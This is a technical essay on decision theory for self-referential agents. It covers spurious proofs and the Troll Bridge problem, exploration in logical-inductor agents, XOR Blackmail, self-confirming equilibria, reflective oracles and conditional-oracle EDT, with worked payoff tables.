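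The guarantee against harmful spurious proofs holds only when an agent evaluates its own choice. Soares and Fallenstein apply the same method to a program that always chooses Low, although the payoffs would be 3 for High, 2 for Medium and 1 for Low. PA proves that the program doesn't choose Medium, and therefore that choosing Medium would bring it 3. If the method checks Medium before High, it identifies Medium as the program's best action.

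Models of PA are the easiest way to see what such an agent treats as an alternative. A model of PA is a structure in which all of PA's axioms hold. The ordinary natural numbers form one model, and others also contain elements larger than every ordinary number. PA proves exactly the statements that are true in all its models. So "if the agent takes the five, it gets $5" is provable when the agent gets $5 in every model in which it takes the five.

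If the agent actually takes the ten, it takes the five only in models where some false statements of arithmetic hold. If PA is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency, so it has models in which "PA is inconsistent" is true. These models contain an extra element that behaves like the code number of a proof of a contradiction, although no such proof exists. An agent with the chicken rule takes the five in models where the statement "PA proves that the agent doesn't take the five" is true.

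These alternatives are strange but harmless in the five-and-ten problem. The world program is the same in every model, so the agent gets $5 in any model where it takes the five and $10 in any model where it takes the ten. The alternatives can mislead the agent if its payoff depends on whether PA is consistent.

### The troll under the bridge

*Troll Bridge* (2019) presents such a problem, and credits the results mainly to Sam Eisenstat. An agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll will blow the bridge up if the agent crosses for a bad reason, such as unsound logic. The payoffs are:

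| What the agent does | PA is consistent | PA is inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| crosses | +10 | −10 |
| stays | 0 | 0 |

The agent crosses only if it can prove a higher payoff for crossing than for staying. As far as anyone knows, PA is consistent, so an agent that crossed would get 10. The agent nevertheless proves that crossing would bring −10. Let *Q* be "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". Working in PA:

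1. Suppose *Q* is provable, and suppose the agent crosses.
2. Staying provably brings 0, so the agent must have crossed because it proved that crossing brings 10.
3. PA has then proved that crossing brings both −10 and 10, and therefore that the agent does not cross.
4. But the agent did cross, and PA can prove this too by checking the proof that made it cross. PA is therefore inconsistent.
5. The troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
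6. So if *Q* is provable, *Q* is true.
7. By Löb's theorem, PA proves *Q*.

The agent compares −10 with 0 and stays. As in the five-and-ten problem, its conclusion about the rejected action is true only because the agent doesn't take that action.

An earlier version, in Eisenstat's *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* (2015), has payoffs of 10 or 0 for the risky action and 5 for the safe one. Eisenstat was testing Scott Garrabrant's idea that proof length could separate genuine counterfactuals from spurious ones. Under Garrabrant's proposal, if a proof that an action leads to one result is much shorter than any proof that it leads to the opposite, the first result would count as what would really happen.

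Eisenstat limited the agent's search to proofs up to a certain length. PA then has a short proof that the risky action would yield 0, and the proof's length grows only with the logarithm of the limit. Any proof that the action would yield 10 must be longer than the limit, because the agent would act on a shorter one. The length test therefore favors the wrong answer.

### A flaw in the agent or an unfair problem

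Staying may be reasonable for an agent that acts only on proof, because it can't prove that PA is consistent and so can't prove that the bridge is safe. *Troll Bridge* objects instead to the agent's certainty that the bridge would blow up, when the agent should arguably be unsure. The agent also reasons as if crossing could make PA inconsistent.

Eisenstat locates the mistake in the step from the agent's action back to the proof search that caused it. An observer who saw the agent cross could reasonably infer that it had found a proof. But an agent deciding whether to cross wants to know what crossing would cause, and crossing can't affect whether PA is consistent. Stalnaker's distinction between evidential and causal claims applies here too. "If the agent crossed, PA is inconsistent" is a sound inference about an agent with this source code, but "if the agent were to cross, PA would be inconsistent"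 is very hard to believe.

*Troll Bridge* compares proof-based agents to EDT agents because both evaluate an action by adding it to what they know, as if they had observed it. The paper also compares the problem to the smoking lesion, a standard objection to EDT. In this imaginary case, a lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, but smoking itself is harmless. An EDT agent may still refuse to smoke because smoking would be evidence of the lesion.

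A reader of *Troll Bridge* defended the agent's refusal to cross. The reader argued that if the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and so proved its own logic consistent. Since only an inconsistent logic can do that, the reader concluded that the agent should not cross. The reply was that a chess player should not reject a bold move because only a bad player would make it and they would therefore expect to play badly afterwards. The player has to work out the consequences first, because otherwise the move may look foolish only because the player always rejects it.

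The defence is plausible for an agent that needs proof, but much weaker for one that can weigh risks. *Troll Bridge* describes an agent that gives probability zero to anything its logic refutes. The agent has a chicken rule, which makes it cross if its probability of crossing is zero. Otherwise it chooses the action with the higher expected utility, and stays if there is a tie. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule. If this agent thought crossing carried a 1% chance of the bridge being blown up, crossing should be worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8.

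But the same argument applies. If the agent can prove that crossing brings −10, it will never cross to maximize expected utility. It could then cross only because of the chicken rule, so crossing would bring −10. By Löb's theorem, the agent proves that crossing brings −10 and becomes certain of it. It would refuse to cross even if the explosion reduced its utility by only 0.000001. This refusal is hard to defend as caution, because the agent does not weigh the risk at all.

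*Troll Bridge* argues that the troll can be adapted to each agent, as long as it punishes crossing for a bad reason. This is its answer to the objection that these results depend on details of the agent, such as what it does in a tie. The troll can also punish random exploration, so exploration does not automatically solve the problem.

That adaptability also supports the other reading, that the problem is too contrived to matter. A troll that knows the agent's source code and punishes it for how it reached its decision could cause trouble for many kinds of agent. *Troll Bridge* accepts that the problem may be too hard to solve, and that agents may have to remain vulnerable to such reasoning. In the discussion below it, the author says such cases are not a high priority, and that the ones relevant to catastrophic risk might involve alien superintelligences trolling human-made AI.

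The example is very weak evidence about how often AI systems will make bad decisions, especially since a system that does no logical reasoning about itself can't carry out the argument. But it is a fair test of a proposed definition of "what would happen if", because a correct definition should give the right answer even in strange cases. The probabilistic version is the stronger test because its right answer is clear.

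An agent without the chicken rule is vulnerable to spurious proofs in problems as simple as choosing between two bills, but adding the rule makes it vulnerable to the Troll Bridge problem. *Troll Bridge* describes spurious proofs as a much more common danger, so it doesn't recommend dropping the rule without another way to exclude them. According to *Löb's Theorem*, the subject was a major focus at MIRI from about 2011 to 2016 and became much less important after the invention of logical inductors, which assign probabilities to mathematical statements instead of relying only on proofs.

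### Supposing something that contradicts itself

Bob could hold a reserve belief about Ann's pass because her passing was unexpected but not contradictory. If an agent can prove that it takes the five, the supposition that it takes the ten contradicts what it knows. In classical logic a contradiction implies every statement, so the supposition implies both that taking the ten brings $10 and that it brings $0. We can't apply a rule for conditioning on probability-zero events until we decide which of the agent's beliefs, or which laws of logic, to give up.

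People seem able to reason from an impossible supposition without concluding that everything follows from it. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of P = NP, the claim that a computer can quickly solve any problem whose solutions it can quickly check. One can imagine how internet security would fail if P = NP were true, and the reasoning would still seem sensible after a proof that it was false. Nolan (1997), in *Impossible Worlds*, proposes using impossible worlds for such reasoning, just as possible worlds are used for ordinary counterfactuals. An agent would still need to know which impossible world to consult, and Soares and Fallenstein doubt whether a satisfactory general method exists.

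The chicken rule avoids the contradiction by keeping the agent from proving what it will do. For each action, there is then a model of PA in which the agent takes it, and a theorist could treat these models as states and assign probabilities to them. But in Troll Bridge, PA proves that crossing brings −10, so the bridge blows up in every model in which the agent crosses. No tremble or ranking of those models can give crossing a value of 10. The models allow only this wrong answer about the bridge, unlike Bob's beliefs, which allowed every answer about Ann's next move.

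Probabilistic agents can make a similar mistake without any contradiction. In an example from Soares and Fallenstein's *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2014), an agent is almost certain to take a bad action and would take the best one only if cosmic rays damaged its hardware. Conditional on taking the best action, it expects to be damaged and to pay a large sum for a reset, so the best action may look worse than the bad one. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), an agent that considers an action that its policy gives probability zero infers that it must be in a different universe from the actual one. A designer can at least give these agents different conditional beliefs without breaking any rule of probability. The agent at the bridge, by contrast, would have to reject a theorem or stop using "if the agent crosses, it gets −10" as a description of what would happen if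 it crossed.

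## Exploration: learning about an action by sometimes taking it

An agent that avoids an action never sees what it would have led to, so the agent can keep a false belief about that action however much experience it gains. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) describes games in which this happens. In a self-confirming equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to that player's beliefs, which are correct about everything that happens in play but may be wrong about the rest of the game tree. Nash equilibrium is stricter because it requires correct beliefs at every node.

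### Beliefs that experience never tests

Fudenberg and Levine (2009) give a small example in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*. A government chooses high or low redistribution, and an investor then decides whether to invest. Investing costs 1 and brings 2, and good luck brings the investor another 2 half the time. Under low redistribution, the investor keeps everything and does better by investing, with an average payoff of 2. Under high redistribution, the investor gets 1 minus the cost of any investment, and so does better by not investing. The government's payoff is the same as the investor's, plus 1/2 for fairness if it chooses high redistribution.

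| Policy | What the investor does | Government's payoff | What the government expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| High redistribution | does not invest | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Low redistribution | invests | 2 | 1 |

The government expects only 1 from low redistribution because it wrongly believes the investor would still not invest. It therefore chooses high redistribution, sees no investment, and gets exactly the 1.5 it expected.

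This outcome is also a Nash equilibrium, in which the investor's strategy includes an empty threat not to invest under low redistribution. The self-confirming account is more natural because the government is simply mistaken. In other games, a self-confirming equilibrium can have an outcome that no Nash equilibrium has, for example because two players disagree about what a third would do. Kamada (2010), in *Strongly Consistent Self‐Confirming Equilibrium*, found a counterexample to one of the original paper's theorems about when the two concepts agree.

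The government could correct its mistake by considering the investor's payoffs, which make investing the better choice under low redistribution. Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine developed a version of the concept in which players use what they know about each other's payoffs to predict moves they never see. Such predictions are less reliable in longer games, where a surprising move, such as Ann's pass, may be evidence that the other player's payoffs are not what they seemed.

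The other remedy is to experiment, but a small experiment can mislead. In another of Fudenberg and Levine's examples, two countries grant monopolies to attract a foreign investor. Occasionally one country refuses, and the investor puts all its money into the other. The records show that a country without monopolies gets nothing, while one with them produces a total benefit of at least 3. If both countries refused, the investor would still invest in both, and the benefit would be 4 in each. But the two countries never refuse together, so this outcome never appears in the records.

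Patient players have more reason to experiment, since they can use what they learn for longer. But *Superstition and Rational Learning* (2005) shows that even very patient players may correct only some of their false beliefs. In one of its games, three players take turns choosing whether to drop or pass. A player who drops ends the game and gets 1, while the others get 0. If all three pass, each gets 2. Suppose player 3 would pass, but player 2 expects player 3 to drop. Player 2 would then drop, so player 1 does better by dropping immediately.

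Player 1 moves in every game and can try passing now and then without losing much, but this only confirms that player 2 drops. Player 2 could discover the truth by passing, but rarely gets a turn and so would have little use for the knowledge. All three players can therefore keep missing the payoff of 2. False beliefs about what happens two or more steps away from normal play are harder to correct than false beliefs about what happens one step away.

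Laboratory experiments suggest that such mistakes are expensive. Fudenberg and Levine distinguish between losses that players could recognise from their own games and losses that only experimenting would reveal. In centipede games, players lost about seven times as much by stopping too early as by generously passing at the end. Someone in Ann's position who always takes at node 1 never finds out how often people in Bob's position would pass.

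### AI agents that learn from play

Recent results about AI agents have the same limitation. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) studies agents that play the same game with each other repeatedly. Each agent updates its beliefs about the others' strategies by Bayes' rule and eventually responds almost optimally to those beliefs. The main theorem also assumes that no agent gives probability zero to anything that could actually happen in play, and it excludes a class of games in which learning and choosing well can conflict.

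Under these conditions, the agents' play eventually comes close to that of an approximate Nash equilibrium on almost every path that play could actually take. Their complete strategies need not form a Nash equilibrium, because the equilibrium that produces nearly the same moves may prescribe different responses to moves nobody makes. Kang says that agents can continue to disagree about histories they never reach.

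Kang also describes a more specific procedure, in which an agent picks one hypothesis about its opponent at random, according to its current beliefs, and plays a best response to it. With a finite list of hypotheses, the agent can identify the opponent's true strategy, but only if every wrong hypothesis predicts noticeably different moves from the true one along the actual path of play. For example, the agent can't distinguish "always cooperate" from "cooperate until the other player defects" if nobody defects.

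To test the theory, Kang had copies of Qwen 3.5-27B, a small language model, play five games against each other for 200 rounds. There were 20 matches of each game for each of three ways of choosing. In one version, the model chose a move directly. In another it predicted the opponent's next move and responded to that. In the third it used the sampling procedure and planned many rounds ahead. The scores show how often the players' moves in rounds 161 to 180 matched an equilibrium:

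| How the model chose | Any listed equilibrium | A specified cooperative equilibrium | The same, with payoffs learned from noisy results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly | 0–64.5% | 0% | 0–5% |
| Predicting the next move | 100% | 100% in one game, 0% in four | 0% |
| Sampling and planning ahead | 87.8–100% | 92.5–98% | 71–98% |

These are strong results for a small model with no special training, but they cover only moves the players made. In the prisoner's dilemma, the specified equilibrium was to cooperate until someone defected and then defect forever. Mutual cooperation gave each player a payoff of 3 per round. Defecting against a cooperator gave 5 once, then 0 in every later round if the opponent carried out the punishment. Each agent had instructions to expect this strategy from its opponent. If both agents believed this and cooperated, neither learned whether the other would have punished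 a defection. Testing that would require putting an agent in a position it would not normally reach, such as the round after an unexpected defection.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) addresses an older problem. For Bayesian players to learn to predict one another, each must give positive probability to the strategies the others really use. But those strategies are best responses to beliefs about everyone's strategies, and for decades theorists found only small classes of strategies that met this requirement. The paper constructs a class that contains every computable strategy as well as the players' best responses. It uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will probably do, even when those programs can consult the oracle too. If a program queries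 the oracle about which of two outputs the program is more likely to produce and then produces the other, the oracle avoids a contradiction by answering at random.

Bayesian players in this class converge to approximate Nash play without deliberately exploring if they know the rules of the repeated game. If they could be in any computable game, they may believe that exploring is too dangerous, so Wyeth and colleagues prove convergence for agents that use Thompson sampling instead. Such an agent picks a hypothesis about its whole environment at random, according to its current beliefs, acts on it for a while, and then picks again. It sometimes acts on a hypothesis it considers unlikely, and so tries actions it would otherwise reject. The probability that each agent is responding almost optimally then approaches 1.

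### A tremble that really happens

Exploration is a tremble that the agent actually carries out, whereas players in Selten's theory need only allow for mistakes. The agent occasionally takes each action and learns from the result. In the simplest version, epsilon exploration, it takes each action with a small fixed probability ε and otherwise takes the one that looks best.

*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* shows why an agent that uses a logical inductor might need to explore. The inductor works like a market in which computer programs trade contracts that pay out if a given mathematical statement is true. The prices serve as probabilities, and traders that bet well become richer and have more influence on prices. The agent is also a program, so "the agent takes the ten in this round" is a mathematical statement that the traders can bet on.

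Suppose the agent faces the five-and-ten problem again and again. Each time, it uses the market to estimate its payoff conditional on taking each bill, then takes the bill with the higher estimate. One trader starts with most of the money and bets that the five would bring $5 and the ten would bring nothing. A bet that is conditional on an action is void if the agent doesn't take that action, and the trader gets its stake back. Each round then goes as follows:

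1. The trader's bets make the five look worth $5 and the ten look worth $0.
2. The agent takes the five.
3. The bet about the five was correct, and the bet about the ten is void.
4. The trader has lost nothing, so it can make the same bets in the next round.

Other traders may bet that taking the ten would bring $10, but their bets are void too, so they can't make money by being right, and the false estimate can last forever. The example is a worst case that depends on one trader starting with most of the money. It shows that a logical inductor can fail in this way, but not how likely this is.

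Exploration settles the bets. If the agent takes the ten at random in 1% of rounds, the trader loses its bet about the ten roughly once every hundred rounds and eventually runs out of money. The estimate for the ten then approaches $10, and the agent takes the ten except when exploring. If it explores by taking the five in 1% of rounds, exploration costs it an average of five cents per round.

A reader of *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* asked whether it would be enough to add traders who keep the estimated probability of every action above ε, without the agent having to take any of those actions. Another reader replied that the bad trader loses money only when the agent takes the action.

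Exploration is not always necessary. In this example, the world program makes it easy to prove that taking the ten brings $10. As another comment points out, an inductor that respects the rules of logic and gives probability 1 to whatever has been proved would get the answer right. Exploration is for problems where the agent can't prove what its actions would bring and has to generalise from experience. Even then, it tests some beliefs very slowly. For example, an agent that makes each unusual move 1% of the time will make two particular unusual moves in a row about once in 10,000 attempts.

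### Exploring less and less often

With a fixed ε, the agent never stops paying for exploration. It could explore less often as time goes on, but if it cuts back too quickly, a rich trader could survive all its losses. Let *n* be the number of the round:

| Chance of exploring in round *n* | Expected explorations in a million rounds | Expected explorations over all rounds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
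| 1/100 | 10,000 | unlimited | the bad trader goes broke, but the cost never falls |
| 1/2ⁿ | about 1 | 1 | the cost disappears, but the bad trader may survive |
| 1/*n* | about 14 | unlimited | the bad trader goes broke and the cost per round approaches zero |

The last schedule is an example of density-zero exploration, so called because the share of rounds in which the agent explores tends to zero.

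A trader can still exploit this schedule by betting against the ten only in certain rounds, for example rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The agent's chances of exploring in those rounds are 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to only 2. A rich enough trader can afford those losses and make the agent choose badly in infinitely many rounds, and these may be the most important ones.

The agent can prevent this by giving a positive weight to every pattern of rounds that a trader could recognise, with the weights adding up to 1. In the *k*th round of a pattern with weight *p*, that pattern adds *p*/*k* to the chance of exploring. The agent then explores infinitely often within every pattern, while its overall chance of exploring still tends to zero.

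However, this guarantee is about the infinite future. A pattern with a weight of 1/100 would have to occur about 10⁴³ times before its own contribution added up to one expected exploration, and no real agent could wait that long to correct its beliefs.

### Predictors and exploration

An action taken to explore may have different consequences from the same action taken because it looks best. Daniel Kokotajlo gives an example in the discussion of *XOR Blackmail & Causality* (Abram Demski, 2017). If someone knows that the agent betrayed them only because it was exploring, they may forgive it and cooperate next time. The agent would then conclude that betrayal is harmless, although a deliberate betrayal would not be.

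*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* uses a variant of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which a predictor rewards the agent based on what it expects the agent to do. For illustration, suppose the agent keeps the bill it takes and also gets $100 times the probability the predictor assigned to the agent taking the $5 bill. The predictor has the same beliefs as the agent, so it knows the agent's habits but can't tell when the agent will explore.

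| What the agent usually does | Payoff from taking the five | Payoff from taking the ten |
|---|---|---|
| takes the five 99% of the time | $104 | $109 |
| takes the ten 99% of the time | $6 | $11 |

Whatever its habit, the agent observes that taking the ten earns $5 more than taking the five. It therefore learns to take the ten almost every time and earns about $11 per round, whereas a habit of taking the five would have earned it about $104. Something similar happens in a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent that tries to imitate the agent. If both start by cooperating, the opponent does not anticipate the agent's random defections, so they give the agent a high payoff. The agent learns to defect, and the opponent then learns to expect defection.

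A supporter of CDT might accept this result, since the predictor has already made its prediction by the time the agent chooses. But the agent in the example follows EDT, which is supposed to account for any connection between the choice and the prediction. Exploration hides that connection, because the agent learns from a random move what happens when it departs from its habit, not what would happen if it had a different habit.

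A more powerful predictor that could foresee each exploration would reverse the result. Taking the five would then bring $105 and taking the ten $10, so the agent would learn to take the five. A designer might therefore try to make exploration easier to foresee, for example by having an early, less powerful stage of the logical inductor decide when to explore. But by the time the agent chooses, it can also work out whether it is exploring. If it knows that it isn't, and that it takes the five whenever it isn't exploring, it again assigns probability zero to taking the ten.

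Hiding this knowledge from the agent has the same drawback as hiding a prediction of its choice, because the agent may need that knowledge for other purposes.

### XOR Blackmail

Randomized experiments normally help separate what an action causes from what merely goes along with it, which is why medical researchers assign treatments at random. In XOR Blackmail, an exploring agent runs such an experiment and still gets the wrong answer.

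Suppose there is a 1% chance of a disaster that would cost the agent $2,000. A blackmailer can perfectly predict both the disaster and the agent's behavior. The blackmailer sends a letter asking for $1,000 if exactly one of two things is true (a condition called "XOR" in logic): the disaster happens, or the agent would pay on receiving the letter. Paying has no effect on the disaster.

| | Agent would pay | Agent would refuse |
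|---|---|---|
| **Disaster** | no letter | letter |
| **No disaster** | letter | no letter |

An agent that always refuses loses an average of $20 per round, from the disaster alone. One that always pays loses an average of $1,010, because it also hands over $1,000 in the 99% of rounds without a disaster. But once the letter has arrived, paying is a sure sign that there is no disaster, and refusing is a sure sign that there is one. An EDT agent therefore expects to lose $1,000 if it pays and $2,000 if it refuses, so it pays.

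Now suppose the agent usually refuses but pays at random 1% of the time, and the blackmailer can foresee when it will pay. The agent receives a letter in about 2% of rounds. Half of these letters arrive because of a disaster, and the agent refuses. The other half arrive because the agent is about to pay, and there is no disaster. In its records, paying always goes with safety and refusing always goes with disaster, so it learns to pay.

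According to Demski, the problem is that the rule for sending letters correlates the random choice itself with the disaster. The agent chooses only after receiving a letter, and the blackmailer has already selected the cases in which the agent receives one. Judging each action only by the rounds in which the agent explored, one way to imitate CDT, does not help because those rounds went through the same selection.

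At first Demski could not find a causal diagram that represented the problem properly, but later added one to the post. In this diagram, nothing in the model causes the disaster. Whether the blackmailer sends the letter depends on both the disaster and the abstract fact of what the agent would do on seeing the letter. A CDT agent with this diagram sees that paying has no effect on the disaster, and refuses. But it must already have the diagram, because the results of its own exploration suggest a different one.

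Some ways of exploring produce the right action for a bad reason. Suppose the agent's rule is to do something else whenever it is more than 99% sure what it will do, and that disasters happen much less than 1% of the time. If the agent often paid, almost every letter it received would have been sent because it was going to pay. On seeing a letter, it would become more than 99% sure that it would pay, and the rule would make it refuse. The blackmailer foresees this and seldom writes. The agent avoids most of the payments, but it refuses because it is too confident that it will pay, and it never understands that paying is useless.

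### Actions too dangerous to try

Exploration also requires that the agent can carry on after trying an action. An agent with a 1 in 1,000 chance of taking a fatal action at each decision has about a 63% chance of taking it within 1,000 decisions. Density-zero exploration only delays the problem, because the schedule must still produce an unlimited number of explorations to bankrupt bad traders. The agent will therefore almost certainly take the fatal action eventually.

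The convergence result for Thompson sampling does not remove this danger, because it compares the agent's prospects with the best it could do from its current position. An agent that has already ruined itself can satisfy this condition by doing as well as its remaining options allow.

But an agent that never tries actions it believes to be fatal can't learn from its own experience which of those beliefs are false. It may be in the same position as the government that never tries low redistribution, though it has a much better reason not to experiment. The agent has to rely on other evidence, such as what happened to other agents or a well-tested theory of how the action works. Fudenberg and Levine similarly conclude that a government needs to understand what causes what, because data from one economic policy can be a poor guide to another.

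### Whether exploration is a hack

Some researchers regard exploration as a hack when an agent has to make only one choice. They argue that a good decision theory should not need the agent to act at random with some small probability. An agent that hasn't finished thinking may still find a good argument for any of its options, and this ordinary uncertainty should be enough to give each option a positive probability.

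Exploration is standard in machine learning. In a multi-armed bandit problem, for example, an agent repeatedly chooses between slot machines with unknown payouts. If it never retried a machine that performed badly at first, it might underestimate that machine forever. Most algorithms for these problems therefore include some exploration.

The critics answer that a bandit algorithm explores because it can use the information later. Suppose one machine always pays $5. Another has a 20% chance of always paying $10 and an 80% chance of always paying nothing. With a single play, the second machine pays only $2 on average, so the agent should choose the first. With 100 plays, choosing the first machine every time earns $500. Trying the second machine once and then using whichever is better earns an average of 2 + 99 × (0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 5) = $596, so the agent's own beliefs give it a good reason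 to experiment. In a single choice there is no later play, so the only purpose of exploring is to keep the conditional probabilities defined.

This is a good answer for a true one-off choice, because an agent gains nothing from a random chance of taking the five if it will never face the problem again. But an agent based on a logical inductor treats each choice as one of a series, and simpler versions of itself have faced the earlier ones. What those versions learned by exploring can help it now if the earlier problems were similar enough. The critics' proposal also solves only part of the problem, because an agent that is unsure what it will do can still undervalue an option.

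Demski defends exploration on different grounds, as a clue to how counterfactual reasoning works. Proof-based agents with the chicken rule take rejected actions only in nonstandard models of arithmetic, which Demski sees as the limit of exploration as its probability shrinks to zero. The chicken rule without real exploration seems to work only when the agent already knows the logical structure of its situation. If the agent has to learn that structure, Demski thinks it must sometimes really explore.

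## Imagined trembles and ranked beliefs about one's own action

An agent that already knows how its payoff depends on its action does not need to take the ten to learn its value. It lacks only a conditional probability, which it might get by imagining that it takes the ten with some tiny probability. Unlike real exploration, these imagined trembles do not lower its payoff, because they never happen. The hard part is defining them for an agent that must also predict itself accurately.

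### Oracles for programs that predict each other

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) illustrates the difficulty of such predictions with matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs that can predict each other perfectly. Whatever they choose, one of them loses and could have won by switching, so no pair of choices is consistent.

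A reflective oracle, an imaginary device that Wyeth and colleagues also use, avoids the contradiction by sometimes answering at random. A program can ask it whether a given program returns 1 with probability above *p*. The oracle answers yes if the probability is higher than *p*, no if it is lower, and may give either answer if they are equal. A program that does the opposite of what the oracle predicts returns 1 exactly half the time, so neither answer is wrong.

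Fallenstein and colleagues use the oracle to build a CDT agent. The agent works out what the world program would pay if someone replaced its output with each action in turn, with utilities scaled to lie between 0 and 1. It then asks the oracle about a program that returns 1 with probability

(utility of the ten − utility of the five + 1) / 2

If the ten is worth 1 and the five 0.5, this is 0.75, which is more than 1/2, so the agent takes the ten. When several such agents play each other, they play a Nash equilibrium, and for every Nash equilibrium there is a reflective oracle that leads them to it.

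Unlike an EDT agent, which must condition on its own action, this agent never does. When an EDT agent conditions on an action of probability zero, an ordinary reflective oracle may give it any answer, so the prediction that the EDT agent takes the five can be self-fulfilling.

### Conditional-oracle EDT

Jessica Taylor's conditional-oracle EDT, or COEDT, is meant to exclude that outcome. *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* treats payoffs as chances of winning a fixed prize. The agent asks its oracle whether it is more likely to win given that it takes the ten or given that it takes the five. The ten is better if

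P(wins and takes ten) × P(takes five) > P(wins and takes five) × P(takes ten)

If the agent never takes the ten, both sides are zero and the oracle may answer as it likes. COEDT therefore tests a proposed pattern of answers by looking at cases close to it:

1. Choose the oracle at random, giving every possible set of answers some positive probability. The agent then takes each action some of the time.
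2. Work out which answers would be accurate about an agent that behaves like this.
3. Repeat with random choices that come closer and closer to the proposed pattern. The pattern passes if the accurate answers approach it too.

The full definition also allows averages over several such sequences, which Taylor needed in order to prove that some pattern always passes.

In the simplest version of the five-and-ten problem, only taking the ten wins the prize. Suppose the proposed pattern is that the agent always takes the five. In any nearby case where the agent sometimes takes the ten, however rarely, it wins exactly when it takes the ten, so the accurate answer is to take the ten. The proposed pattern fails because the accurate answers never approach "always take the five". "Always take the ten" passes because the accurate answers already agree with it.

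Taylor compares this to Selten's perfect equilibrium, which also requires choices to be optimal while the trembles are still present. COEDT applies the same test to an agent's beliefs about itself. The agent evaluates taking the five by imagining worlds in which its oracle is very slightly unreliable.

### Sensible plans that fail when needed

An agent with more than two options works as a chain of programs, each of which either takes one option or hands over to the next. The first program might never hand over because it expects the second to choose badly, in which case the second has no reason to choose well. *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* originally argued that the trembles prevent this, but according to a later correction, they sometimes don't.

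An example shows how it can happen. The first program can take $10 or hand over to the second, which can take $15 or nothing. The agent should end up with $15. Now imagine these trembles, where two of the rare cases have probability 1/*n*² and the other has probability 1/*n*:

| First program | Second program's plan | Probability when *n* = 100 | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| takes $10 | take $15 | 0.9898 | $10 |
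| hands over | take nothing | 0.01 | $0 |
| hands over | take $15 | 0.0001 | $15 |
| takes $10 | take nothing | 0.0001 | $10 |

The average payoff is about $0.15 given that the first program hands over, so the first program takes the $10. The average payoff is about $10 given that the second program plans to take the $15, and about $0.10 given that it plans to take nothing, so it plans to take the $15. These answers are accurate for every large *n* and match the limit, in which the first program always takes $10 and the second would always take $15. COEDT therefore lets the agent settle for $10.

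The second program almost always has a sensible plan, but its plan is not sensible in the rare cases where it gets to carry it out. COEDT only constrains what happens with nearly all of the probability, and what would follow an act of probability zero depends on the rest. Selten's independent trembles would rule the example out, but here a single random choice of oracle determines both programs' answers, so their mistakes can be correlated, as they are when Dilmé's players tremble between whole plans.

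Taylor leaves open whether something like the Troll Bridge problem would also defeat COEDT. It seems likely if the troll can recognise when an agent crosses because the oracle answered wrongly. An agent that normally stays would then imagine every crossing ending in an explosion, so staying would look correct.

### Several agents with one oracle

When several COEDT agents interact, they all consult the same randomly chosen oracle, so their actions can be correlated. If every combination of actions has positive probability, equilibrium requires only that each agent expect the same payoff from each of its actions, given that it takes that action. Equilibria in which some combinations never occur depend on how the trembles approach them.

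In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria. Mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium because an agent that imagines defecting may find that the other agent usually defects in the same imagined cases. Mutual defection can be one too, since the two agents need not cooperate in the same imagined cases.

Chicken shows a different limitation. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. In one version, a driver who swerves gets 4, and one who goes straight gets 5 if the other swerves and 0 if they crash. In every COEDT equilibrium where all four outcomes are possible, both drivers average 4. In other equilibria, one driver always swerves and the other always goes straight.

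Both drivers could do slightly better by independently going straight 10% of the time. Each would then average 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 5 = 4.05, which is the most an agent could get if it knew the other driver would choose the same probabilities as it did. But this is not a COEDT equilibrium, because COEDT compares single actions, not different probabilities of taking them. Going straight would average 4.5 and swerving only 4, so each driver would want to go straight more often.

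### Dependency equilibria

Wolfgang Spohn's *Dependency Equilibria* (2007), which aims to show that cooperation in a single prisoner's dilemma can be rational, had already used limits to define the value of unplayed actions in games. A dependency equilibrium is a joint probability distribution over the players' actions. Any action that a player takes with positive probability must have at least as high an expected payoff, conditional on taking it, as any other action. If some action has probability zero, the theorist looks for a sequence of distributions that give every combination of actions positive probability and approach the equilibrium, and compares the limits of the conditional payoffs.

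Spohn, who denied that deliberating agents assign probabilities to their own options, interprets a player's probabilities here as other people's beliefs about that player.

The prisoner's dilemma has a whole family of these equilibria. With the payoffs used earlier, mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and mutual defection 1, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator 0. Let *x* be the probability that each player cooperates. The probabilities of the four outcomes are

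- both cooperate: *x*(1 + *x*)/2
- only Ann cooperates: *x*(1 − *x*)/2
- only Bob cooperates: *x*(1 − *x*)/2
- both defect: (1 − *x*)(2 − *x*)/2

If Ann cooperates, Bob cooperates with probability (1 + *x*)/2, so cooperating is worth 1 + *x* to her. If she defects, he cooperates with probability *x*/2, so defecting is worth 3*x*/2 + (1 − *x*/2), which is also 1 + *x*.

| *x* | Chance Bob cooperates if Ann does | Chance Bob cooperates if Ann defects | Value of either action to Ann |
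|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (as a limit) | 0.50 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 1.9 |
| 1 (as a limit) | 1 | 0.50 | 2 |

In the last row Ann is certain to cooperate, so the 0.50 is a belief about something she will never do. Cooperation is an equilibrium as long as this number is at most 1/2, because above that defecting would be worth more than 2.

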